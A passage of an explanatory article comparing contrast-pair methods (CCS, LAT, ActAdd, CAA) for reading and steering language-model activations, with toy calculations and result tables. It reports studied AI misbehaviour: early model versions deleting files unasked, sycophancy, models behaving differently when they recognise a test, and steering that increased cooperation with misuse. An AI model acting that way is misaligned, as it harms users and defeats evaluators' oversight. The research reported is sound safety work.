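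The printed examples make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Turner and colleagues tried various pairs until they found ones that worked and then showed the best of three completions. The effects were more modest in their larger tests, which asked models to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. ActAdd raised the success rate from 44.5% to 56.4% on OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and from 41.7% to 66.9% on the newer LLaMA-3, but it made the text less fluent in both cases. The user also has to choose the layer and the strength.

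With a single pair, everything that differs between the prompts goes into the vector. "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and frequency as well as sentiment, and there are no more pairs to average out those other differences.

### Linear artificial tomography

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) finds a direction for a concept and uses it to measure that concept. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the method after brain scanning in *Representation Engineering* and described two ways to build its contrast pairs.

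The first way is to ask the model about the concept. To find a direction for truthfulness, the researcher puts a question and an answer into a template that begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer" and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The model's next word would have to be a judgement of truthfulness, so the activation at the last token should reflect that judgement. The researcher collects these activations for many question-and-answer texts, pairs them, and subtracts one activation in each pair from the other. Ideally, one text in each pair is truthful and the other is not, but Zou and colleagues found that random pairs can work too. The template matters a good deal, since accuracy in a test of how pleasant situations are dropped sharply when they gave the model the descriptions without it.

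The second way to build contrast pairs is for things a model does, such as lying. The researcher keeps the text the same and changes the instruction before it. For example, one prompt puts a true statement after "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person". The researcher then cuts the statement off after its first token, its second token and so on, and compares the two activations at each cut, so one statement supplies many pairs.

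Both versions then apply PCA to the difference vectors and take the first component as the "reading vector". To score a new text, the researcher measures how far its activation lies along this vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough. PCA doesn't determine which end of the direction means "honest", so the researcher uses a few labelled examples to identify it.

PCA normally begins by subtracting the average from the data, which can remove the difference between honest and dishonest activations. Suppose that, in a simple model with two coordinates, the honest activation minus the dishonest one is (0, 1) for every statement. The average is also (0, 1), so subtracting it leaves only zeros, and PCA finds no direction. LAT avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The differences become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1), which average zero and vary only along coordinate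 2, so PCA returns the direction that separates honest from dishonest activations.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyses the same idealised case, in which all pairs differ by one constant vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly, but PCA can't, because it finds the direction in which the differences vary most and here they don't vary. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, includes a version of PCA that solves this problem in another way, by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both activations so that every pair contributes a vector and its exact opposite.

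On held-out examples, the honesty vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. That could mean only that it detected the instruction. Zou and colleagues therefore tried it on scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as explaining to the police how someone died. The scores looked clearly different in honest and dishonest replies, but the evidence is a handful of examples. The detector also responded when the model was only considering what would happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a reply where the model refused to use it. Zou and colleagues concluded that the detector may not reliably track intent.

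### Contrast vectors and fine-tuning

A researcher can also steer a model by adding a reading vector to its activations, but this shifts the activations in the same direction for every input. Zou and colleagues proposed a "contrast vector" that depends on the input. For each new question, they run the model once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add a fraction of the difference to the activations while the model processes the question itself.

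They do this at several layers, from earliest to latest. Changing an early layer alters all the later ones, so they recompute the difference at each layer after changing the earlier ones. This takes more than three times the usual computation.

To avoid this cost, they also trained the model to produce the shifted activations without help. Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) adds small trainable matrices to the model and leaves the original weights alone. For a plain input x, with x⁺ and x⁻ as the same input under the two opposite instructions, the training target at a given layer is

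target = h(x) + α[h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

The activations on the right come from the original model, and α sets the strength. Training reduces the distance between this target and the adapted model's activations for x. Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and trained for 40 to 80 steps. The trained model runs without contrast pairs.

They compared these methods on the version of TruthfulQA where the model must pick the one true answer from a list. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's family of open models. Accuracies are in per cent.

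| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd (a variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The fixed vectors raised the models' accuracy by 3 to 7 points, and the contrast vector raised it by 17 or 18. Asking the models directly to be more truthful had not raised their accuracy, but amplifying the effect of that instruction did.

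### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language, as its developers would like. Option (A) is yes and option (B) is no. The target behaviour is corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct or change the model, so (A) is the matching answer. Both texts in the pair contain the whole question and both options, and they differ only in their final token, which is the letter A in one and B in the other.

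The researcher records the activation at the answer letter, subtracts the non-matching side from the matching side, and averages over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, matching letter) − h(question, non-matching letter)]

Panickssery and colleagues looked for corrigibility at the letter of the model's answer. In a post about the work, *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, Turner (2024) explained that a model that has just given an answer is "ready to explain" it. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting Llama 2 continue after each letter. It usually went on to justify the answer they had put there, including answers it wouldn't normally give.

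To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector v to the activations at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. Panickssery and colleagues tested all the layers and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

They studied seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 pairs for each vector and 50 separate questions for testing. Besides corrigibility, the behaviours included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (making things up), refusal, and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The multiple-choice score is the average probability that the model assigned to the answer matching the behaviour. For the open-ended score, the model answered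 freely and GPT-4 rated the behaviour from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: −1 | No steering | +1 | Open-ended: −1 | No steering | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
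| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

(The name "survival instinct" is misleading. The instructions to GPT-4 give a high score for accepting shutdown, and adding the vector made the model more willing to be unplugged.)

Most of the scores moved in the intended direction, some by a lot. Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across all seven behaviours, but the table includes exceptions. Adding the sycophancy vector made sycophantic multiple-choice answers less likely, as it also did on the 13B model. Refusal hardly changed in free text. Even so, vectors made from single letters affected whole paragraphs, which is hard to explain if they had captured only the letters.

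A system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) is a simpler way to change behaviour than CAA. On the 13B model, the CAA vector alone raised the multiple-choice score more than the prompt did for four of the seven behaviours. Using both gave the highest score for five. For corrigibility, for example, the score was 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with the prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both.

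Fine-tuning the 7B model on the same questions produced higher open-ended scores than the vector for five of the seven behaviours. The exceptions were myopic reward and sycophancy, and the model fine-tuned for sycophancy had only 44% accuracy even on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on. Panickssery and colleagues had not searched for the best fine-tuning settings. They had tried several system prompts, but acknowledged that they might have found better ones with more effort. Making the vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took about ten minutes on two.

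To test whether steering damaged the model's general abilities, Panickssery and colleagues used questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and reduced each question to two options. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. With steering, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which they considered an insignificant change. But guessing would give 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which lowered the average to 0.57, removed almost half of the model's margin over chance.

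An earlier experiment, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), built a vector by averaging the differences between Llama 2's activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic texts. Subtracting the vector generally made the model's answers less sycophantic, but it sometimes also made them contradict true statements. The vector seems to have represented agreement in general as well as flattery.

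### Discarding or keeping the mean difference

CCS and CAA can start from the same activations, but CCS removes the average difference between the first and second texts in each pair, while CAA keeps it. CCS always puts the text ending in "Yes" first, so the average difference mostly reflects the answer word. CCS subtracts it and searches the remaining variation. CAA puts the text showing the intended behaviour first, so the average difference mostly reflects that behaviour, and CAA ignores the remaining variation.

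In the earlier toy example, coordinate 1 represents the answer word and coordinate 2 represents truth. If we know the right answers, we can subtract the wrong text's vector from the right text's vector, which reverses the last two rows.

| Question | Right answer | Yes minus No (CCS) | Right minus wrong (CAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Is grass green? | Yes | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
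| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| **Average** | | **(2, 0)** | **(0, 1)** |

CCS discards its average, (2, 0), which represents the answer word, while CAA keeps its average, (0, 1), which is exactly the truth direction. CAA needs no search or training because its pairs are already labeled to show which answer is true.

Like CCS, CAA depends on having equal numbers of Yes and No questions. Suppose three of the four right answers are Yes. The right-minus-wrong differences are then (2, 1) three times and (−2, 1) once, and their average is

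[3 × (2, 1) + (−2, 1)] / 4 = (1, 1)

The vector now points as much towards the word "Yes" as towards truth. When it is used as a probe, a false text ending in "Yes", with activation (1, −0.5), scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a true text ending in "No", with activation (−1, 0.5), scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the probe rates the false text as truer. Steering with the vector would make the model say "Yes" more often, whether or not that was the right answer.

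In general, if p is the share of questions whose right answer is Yes, the two averages are

CCS: (2, 2p − 1)

CAA: (2(2p − 1), 1)

The imbalance, 2p − 1, affects both methods. In CCS, it makes the subtraction remove part of the truth signal along with the answer word, while in CAA it leaves the truth signal at full size but mixes the answer word in with it.

| Right answers that are Yes | CCS discards | CAA keeps |
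|---|---|---|
| 50% | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 75% | (2, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| 90% | (2, 0.8) | (1.6, 1) |
| 100% | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

In the bottom row, CCS and CAA compute the same vector. CCS discards all the truth signal, while CAA keeps it in a vector that points mainly towards "Yes".

An imbalance is easy to correct in CAA, unlike in CCS, because the researcher already knows the labels and can drop some of the questions. If the questions are multiple-choice, including each one twice with the options swapped is enough, because the matching answer is then A once and B once.

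The answer letter is a concern for CAA. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 2, they could always separate the texts ending in A from those ending in B. Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers, sometimes suddenly. For refusal, it was absent at layer 9 and clear at layer 10. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that many CAA vectors worked better when the answer matching the behaviour was a particular letter, and that this letter varied by dataset.

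### Which distractors average out

The choice between average and variation also determines what happens to the "Banana" and "Shed" distractor, which defeated CCS, PCA and k-means. In the toy example, it added a third coordinate that was +3 or −3 in each Yes-minus-No difference. Ordering the same pairs by the right answer gives:

| Question | Added word | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Banana | (2, 1, 3) |
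| Is grass green? | Shed | (2, 1, −3) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | Banana | (−2, 1, −3) |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | Shed | (−2, 1, 3) |

The average is (0, 1, 0). The distractor is three times as large as truth in every pair, but it cancels out because it is unrelated to which answer is right.

The added word's effect cancels exactly only because the example is perfectly balanced. If the word is chosen at random for each question, the average effect over N pairs will typically be about 3/√N away from zero. That is 1.5 with four pairs, which is larger than the truth signal, but only 0.18 with 290 pairs, the fewest used for any CAA vector. ActAdd uses a single pair, so the full 3 would remain. This is a good reason to use hundreds of pairs.

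PCA benefits much less from the labels. If we reverse every other row of the table, as LAT does, the differences have a variance of 4 for the answer word, 1 for truth and 9 for the distractor. PCA returns the distractor, as it did without labels. Reversing a difference vector doesn't change the line it lies on, so PCA gives practically the same direction however we order the pairs. LAT's prompts therefore have to make the intended feature vary most. One way to do that is to keep the statement fixed and change only the instruction.

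Zou and colleagues compared several ways of computing a direction for how pleasant a situation is. They measured how accurately each direction classified situations, how strongly it steered the model's text, and how much accuracy fell when they removed it from the activations. The difference of means, which uses labels, did best overall, and PCA and k-means also did well. Logistic regression, the ordinary probe trained with labels, classified best but hardly changed the text, which suggests that a direction can indicate a feature well without being one that the model uses.

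Averaging cannot remove a distractor that always accompanies the intended behaviour. If every honest answer is longer than its dishonest counterpart, length contributes to every difference with the same sign, so it stays in the average however many pairs there are. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, sentence structure, answer format and task framing among the things that often differ between the two sides. CAA's multiple-choice format rules out several of these because both options appear in both texts, but it can't rule out differences in what the options mean, such as whether they agree with the user in general.

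The average is also a poor summary if the individual differences point in many directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the prompts. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, but the effect varied greatly between questions and was often the opposite of the intended one. Steering worked better for behaviours whose difference vectors pointed in similar directions.

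### Different standards of success

CCS is judged on whether it answers each question correctly, and a direction that mixes truth with something else will get some of them wrong. The test for a steering vector is easier. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), which still builds its vectors with CAA, measures success by how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises as the vector's multiplier increases. A vector could do well on this measure even if it combined the behaviour with a general tendency to agree, or if it affected some questions strongly and others not at all.

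The table compares the four methods in their standard forms.

| Method | What differs within a pair | Who knows the label | What the method computes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | The answer to the same question, such as "Yes" or "No" | Nobody during fitting; test labels settle which end means "true" | A probe with consistent and confident outputs, after discarding the mean difference | The probe answers questions correctly |
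| LAT | The instruction ("honest" or "dishonest") before the same text, or the text inside a question about the concept | The researcher, for instructions; pairs of texts can be unlabelled, with a few labels to fix the sign | The first principal component of the differences | The direction detects the concept in new texts, and ideally also changes behaviour |
| ActAdd | The whole prompt, such as "Love" or "Hate" | The person who writes the two prompts | One difference vector, multiplied by a chosen strength | The model's text shifts towards the first prompt and stays fluent |
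| CAA | The answer letter after the same multiple-choice question | The dataset's author, who marks the answer that matches the behaviour | The mean difference, matching minus non-matching | The behaviour becomes more or less common, including in free text |

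## The case that the contrast pairs were the real contribution

The four methods above all compare activations on contrasting texts, but only CCS uses the CCS loss. This suggests that Burns and colleagues were right to use contrast pairs, even if the CCS loss was the wrong way to use them.

The claim that later work vindicated CCS could mean that contrast pairs are an effective part of the method, that later researchers got the idea from CCS, or that the pairs have advanced the original aim of finding out what a model knows when nobody can supply labels. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can test whether the pairs are effective by keeping them and changing the algorithm. Whether later researchers took the pairs from CCS is a historical question, and evidence of progress on the original aim would have to come from questions that people cannot answer. Contrast pairs could work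 very well even if several groups invented them independently and used them only for things that people can label.

The case for vindication is strongest on the first claim. None of the four inventors of CCS appears to have presented the continued use of contrast pairs as a vindication, so other people have made the case.

### The same pairs without the CCS loss

A machine-learning researcher who had not worked on CCS made the case most clearly on 31 May 2023, arguing that the contrast pairs accounted for nearly all of the method's accuracy. The researcher had noticed that colleagues almost always explained its success by the loss and hardly ever mentioned the pairs.

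The evidence came from the original paper, in which Burns and colleagues had applied two simpler methods to the same normalised difference vectors. One used PCA and sorted the questions by whether they fell above or below zero on the first component. The other looked for a direction along which the questions form two separate clumps. It resembles linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. Accuracies are in per cent, with the average standard deviation across prompts in brackets.

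| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 (3.2) |
| Two-clump search | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 69.8 (4.3) |
| PCA | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 (4.7) |

PCA reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, and the two-clump search reached 98%. Neither uses the CCS loss, so the loss can't be what makes the method work.

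Burns and colleagues had similarly reasoned that the main difference between the activations for the two texts in a pair should relate to truth, since the texts are almost identical except that one is true. They reported that the top principal component often captures this difference. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single pair, although the results varied a lot between datasets. Farquhar and colleagues, whose theorems did the most to discredit CCS, also thought that the pairs and standard unsupervised learning might explain much of its performance.

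The figures of 97% and 98% overstate how close the simpler methods came to CCS, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Above that baseline, PCA kept 19.2 of the 21.2 points that CCS gained, or about 91%. The gap matters more in comparison with the model's own answers under calibrated zero-shot prompting, which CCS beat by 4 points and PCA by only 2.

The averages also leave out T0, on which PCA did almost 19 points worse than CCS. T0 had already been trained on most of the datasets, which is a good reason to exclude it when comparing a method with the model's own answers, but a weaker reason when comparing two methods that use the same activations. With T0 included, the average gap between CCS and PCA grows from 2.0 points to 4.8, while the gap between CCS and the two-clump search stays small, at 1.3.

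The researcher who made the case in 2023 suspected that even the small remaining gap between CCS and PCA had nothing to do with the loss. The CCS probe includes an adjustable constant, b, while the PCA classifier always puts its cut-off at zero, so CCS would have had an advantage if the best cut-off was somewhere else. The researcher proposed checking this with AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

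However, b does not move the cut-off that CCS uses to answer questions. CCS answers "Yes" when

(p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)) / 2 > 0.5

which is the same as p(x⁺) > p(x⁻). The sigmoid function always rises, so this holds exactly when

θ·x⁺ + b > θ·x⁻ + b

The constant appears on both sides and cancels, so CCS also sorts the difference vectors at zero. The constant can affect which weights θ training produces, so it may still explain part of the gap, but not in the way the researcher suggested.

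The researcher recommended building on the pairs by running PCA on the difference vectors and then examining several components instead of one. The researcher also thought that the field undervalues contributions like contrast pairs compared with new loss functions. This argument came more than six months before Farquhar and colleagues published their theorems, so it was not an attempt to rescue CCS after its failure. The researcher compared the pairs with earlier work on differences between word vectors, and so did not claim that they were wholly new.

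The same comparison disappointed people who had been drawn to CCS by its loss. They had hoped that writing down the logical properties of truth would be enough to locate it in a model, and that a similar approach might work for other concepts. If PCA does nearly as well, the success of CCS is little evidence for that idea.

### How PCA rewards consistency

PCA and CCS may agree because they look for similar things. Take any direction, and let X be the score of a "Yes" text along it and Y the score of the matching "No" text. Normalisation has already made the average of X and the average of Y zero. PCA looks for the direction in which the difference X − Y varies most. By the standard rule for the variance of a difference,

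Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

When the averages are zero, a variance is just the average of the squares and a covariance is the average of the products. Writing E for an average over all the pairs,

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The terms E[X²] and E[Y²] are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2E[XY] is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Schouten and Bloem credit this decomposition to Nora Belrose and colleagues.

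The decomposition supports the case for the pairs, because it explains how PCA, an ordinary technique, could replace a specially designed loss. It also weakens the claim that the loss contributed nothing. When applied to differences within pairs, PCA still rewards confidence and consistency, which was the idea behind the loss.

But PCA adds the two together, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows three invented directions.

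| Direction | Scores (X, Y) of the pairs | E[X²] + E[Y²] | −2E[XY] | Var(X − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small but opposite | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Large but unrelated | (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Large and identical | (3, 3), (−3, −3) | 18 | −18 | 0 |

The last row is a feature that both texts share, so it cancels. Of the other two directions, PCA picks the one with large but unrelated scores, even though a "Yes" text's score there gives no information about its partner's. CCS would pick the direction with small but opposite scores, because it can increase the weights until its loss there is almost zero, whereas along the unrelated direction it would rate both texts true or both false in half the pairs.

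PCA can replace the CCS loss when truth is the largest remaining difference within the pairs. It may fail when a less consistent feature varies more than truth does.

### Contrast consistency as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem tested both situations on nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They recorded activations at the answer word and at the full stop after it, and ran CCS from 30 random starting points on each dataset. They left out the constant b, so it cannot explain any difference between CCS and PCA in their results.

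They first removed parts of the loss on five datasets where CCS worked well. With both terms, accuracy ranged from 87% to 100%. It was still 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. Without the confidence term, a probe can output 0.5 for everything, which could have been part of the reason. But when they changed the training to block that solution, accuracy was still only 58% to 77%, so the confidence term must do something else as well.

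Their explanation is that a direction can look consistent merely because the data vary little along it. If all the scores are close to zero, the probabilities are all close to 0.5 and add up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. The confidence term favours high variance, which steers CCS away from such directions. Schouten and Bloem thought this was only a rough fix, since it favours high variance even when the intended feature is less prominent. They argued that CCS should look for directions where consistency is high relative to the variance.

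They wrote two versions of this condition. The simpler one starts from the variance of the differences and subtracts the variance of the two sides:

Var(X − Y) − (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = −2E[XY]

Only the consistency part of the decomposition remains. In the table of invented directions, this version gives 2 for the small but opposite direction and 0 for the large but unrelated one, which reverses PCA's choice. The other version divides instead of subtracting, which gives 4/2 = 2 and 8/8 = 1 for the same directions.

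Finding the best direction under either condition is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. It has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. Solving it also gives a full set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how well it meets the condition.

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the subtracting version, CCS and PCA. For CCS, it gives the median of the 30 runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

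| Dataset | Answer word: CCS | PCA | Eigenproblem | Full stop: CCS | PCA | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 (100–100) | 100 | 100 | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 (99–99) | 98 | 98 | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 |
| Cities and countries | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 (94–94) | 94 | 94 | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 |
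| IMDb reviews | 87 (86–88) | 87 | 87 | 88 (87–89) | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 (84–87) | 82 | 84 | 93 (48–94) | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI | 86 (49–90) | 77 | 82 | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 (51–68) | 54 | 53 | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 (46–61) | 49 | 50 | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 |

At the answer word, PCA's accuracy was within a point of the median CCS run's on seven of the nine datasets, as expected from the argument of May 2023. At the full stop, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS scored above 90%. The information was still in the difference vectors, but in later components. The second component was 97% accurate for cities and 92% for Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate for comparisons. Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably found a direction with high overall variance, as in the invented example.

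These results support a more limited version of the case for the pairs. The exact CCS loss isn't needed, since a calculation without sigmoids or gradient descent matched it almost exactly wherever CCS was stable. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) had already found that a different loss, based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its two sides, could produce a probe with very similar weights. But the pairs and PCA were not always enough. On three datasets, the consistency requirement raised accuracy from chance to near perfect.

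Crediting the pairs and crediting the consistency idea are also less opposed than they seem. To calculate E[XY], one has to know which "Yes" text goes with which "No" text. Consistency is therefore something that a researcher can measure only because of the pairs. (Whether the methods that use labels also need this matching is a separate question, which experiments with unmatched pairs can test.)

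The eigenvalues help explain when CCS works. On the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, which suggests that the two sides of the pairs differed mainly in one feature. On SNLI, a test of how one sentence relates to another, the eigenvalues were much closer together, and CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on its starting point. Across the datasets, Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were closer together where CCS was less reliable. On COPA and RTE, all the methods did badly. The pairs therefore seem to explain CCS's failures as well as its successes.

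Schouten and Bloem also used the method to find several features at once. For each city, they wrote four sentences, naming either the correct country or an incorrect one, with and without "not". The first direction they found separated true sentences from false ones. The second depended on whether the country was correct, regardless of the "not", and the third on whether the sentence contained a negation. They in effect followed the 2023 advice to look beyond the first component, but used a different calculation.

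### Contrasting prompts in current use

Researchers at leading laboratories now use contrasting prompts for purposes that have little to do with yes-no questions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described several such uses in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the model was tested.

One use of contrast pairs is to make persona vectors, which represent personality traits or types of character. Anthropic prompts models to act with different personalities, records activations on the text they produce, and contrasts those activations. It used such vectors to investigate why early versions of a model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Steering with persona vectors for rigour or systematic thinking made these actions less likely.

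*Persona Matters* (2026), a study of AI in education, uses a similar procedure and gives more detail. It covers seven traits, each with one system prompt that encourages the trait and another that encourages its opposite. The model answers the same 20 questions under both prompts. The vector is the average activation over the words of one set of answers minus the average over the other. The two answers to a question can differ in many ways, so these pairs are looser than "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

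The contrast is looser still in work on a model's usual character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, used three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including editors, jesters and ghosts, and had the models answer 240 questions under every prompt. They averaged the activations for each role that the models acted out well enough. They also collected answers to the same questions with the model behaving normally. The "Assistant Axis" is the average activation for normal behaviour minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted.

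Steering away from the Assistant end made models more willing to take on other identities. Keeping activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. Lu and colleagues had first noticed the axis as the top principal component of the role vectors, and steering with this component worked about as well as steering with the difference of means. They still recommended the difference of means to anyone repeating the work, because the top component might represent something else in another model. So by 2026, at least one research team preferred simple subtraction to the PCA that the researcher had recommended in 2023.

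Anthropic's tests for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, use pairs much closer to the original kind. An automated system wrote prompts describing situations with the target concept, along with similar, matched prompts without it. Anthropic subtracted the activations on one side from those on the other to get three vectors. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that behave differently when unobserved.

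Anthropic then steered an early version of the model against each vector while testing it in simulated situations designed to reveal bad behaviour. As a control, Anthropic used vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the evaluation-awareness vectors made the model mention being tested less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it. The irrelevant vectors had smaller or insignificant effects. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

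Anthropic's persona vectors are strong evidence that contrast pairs can produce useful vectors, but they provide little evidence about whether researchers got the idea of using them from CCS. As with CAA, the labels are known and the CCS loss isn't used. Anthropic cites its own earlier work as the source of its persona vectors.

The tests for evaluation awareness come closer to the original aim, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. To detect this, Anthropic made a probe from the average difference in activations between prompts that called a situation a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. It compared the probe with a second method, a model trained to describe activations in words. The two sometimes flagged the same conversations, but Anthropic found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the second method's judgements.

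## The case that the credit is borrowed

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) deserves credit for the later methods if their inventors took the idea of contrast pairs from it. Most of the written evidence suggests they didn't. Researchers had been subtracting the representations of contrasting inputs for almost a decade when CCS appeared. The team behind activation addition (ActAdd), which steers a model with the difference between its activations on two prompts, also explained in detail where its idea came from.

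### Vector arithmetic before contrast-consistent search

Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained simple networks to predict words from their context. The networks gave each word a fixed list of numbers, or word vector, and these vectors turned out to support arithmetic:

queen ≈ king + (woman − man)

Suppose word vectors have only two coordinates, one for royalty and one for gender. "Man" is (0, 1), "woman" is (0, −1), "king" is (1, 1) and "queen" is (1, −1). Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (0, −2), and adding this to "king" gives (1, −1), which is "queen". The subtraction cancels everything that "man" and "woman" have in common. The later methods use the same cancellation on whole texts.

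Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) applied principal component analysis (PCA) to such differences in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, a study of gender stereotypes in word vectors. They subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found that a single component explained most of the variation in the differences. Linear artificial tomography (LAT), the representation-reading method of 2023, performs nearly the same calculation on a language model's activations.

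Researchers working on image generators averaged over many examples instead. Larsen and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, studied a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and can turn the list back into a picture. They found vectors in the space of these lists that correspond to visible attributes. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, made a "smile vector" from the average difference between the numbers for smiling and unsmiling faces. Adding it to the numbers for another face makes that face smile. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) also averages over many examples and adds the result.

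White even ran into the same problem with unbalanced data as CAA. Unless the averages contained men and women in equal proportions, the smile vector also made faces less masculine. If women make up 70% of the smiling faces and 40% of the others, the difference between the two averages contains the smile plus 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 of the difference between women's and men's faces. Similarly, a CAA vector picks up the word "Yes" if "Yes" is too often the right answer.

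By 2022, researchers were also adding vectors to the activations of language models. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) had used a separate classifier to push a model's activations towards text with a chosen attribute. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for vectors that would make a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 produce a particular sentence when added to its activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, leaving the model unchanged. By adding and subtracting these vectors, they could change the sentiment of a sentence. Turner and colleagues cite this work for the term "steering vector".

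These precedents show that the later methods could have been invented without CCS, but not which earlier work their inventors had in mind. The best evidence for that is what they wrote at the time.

### From mazes to GPT-2

The closest precursor of ActAdd is an experiment on a maze-solving network. Earlier in 2023, Turner and several others who later worked on ActAdd studied a network with 3.7 million parameters that had learned to move through a maze towards a piece of cheese. They ran it on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without cheese, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the network's activations while it ran, the network behaved much as if the cheese were absent. Adding the vector did little.

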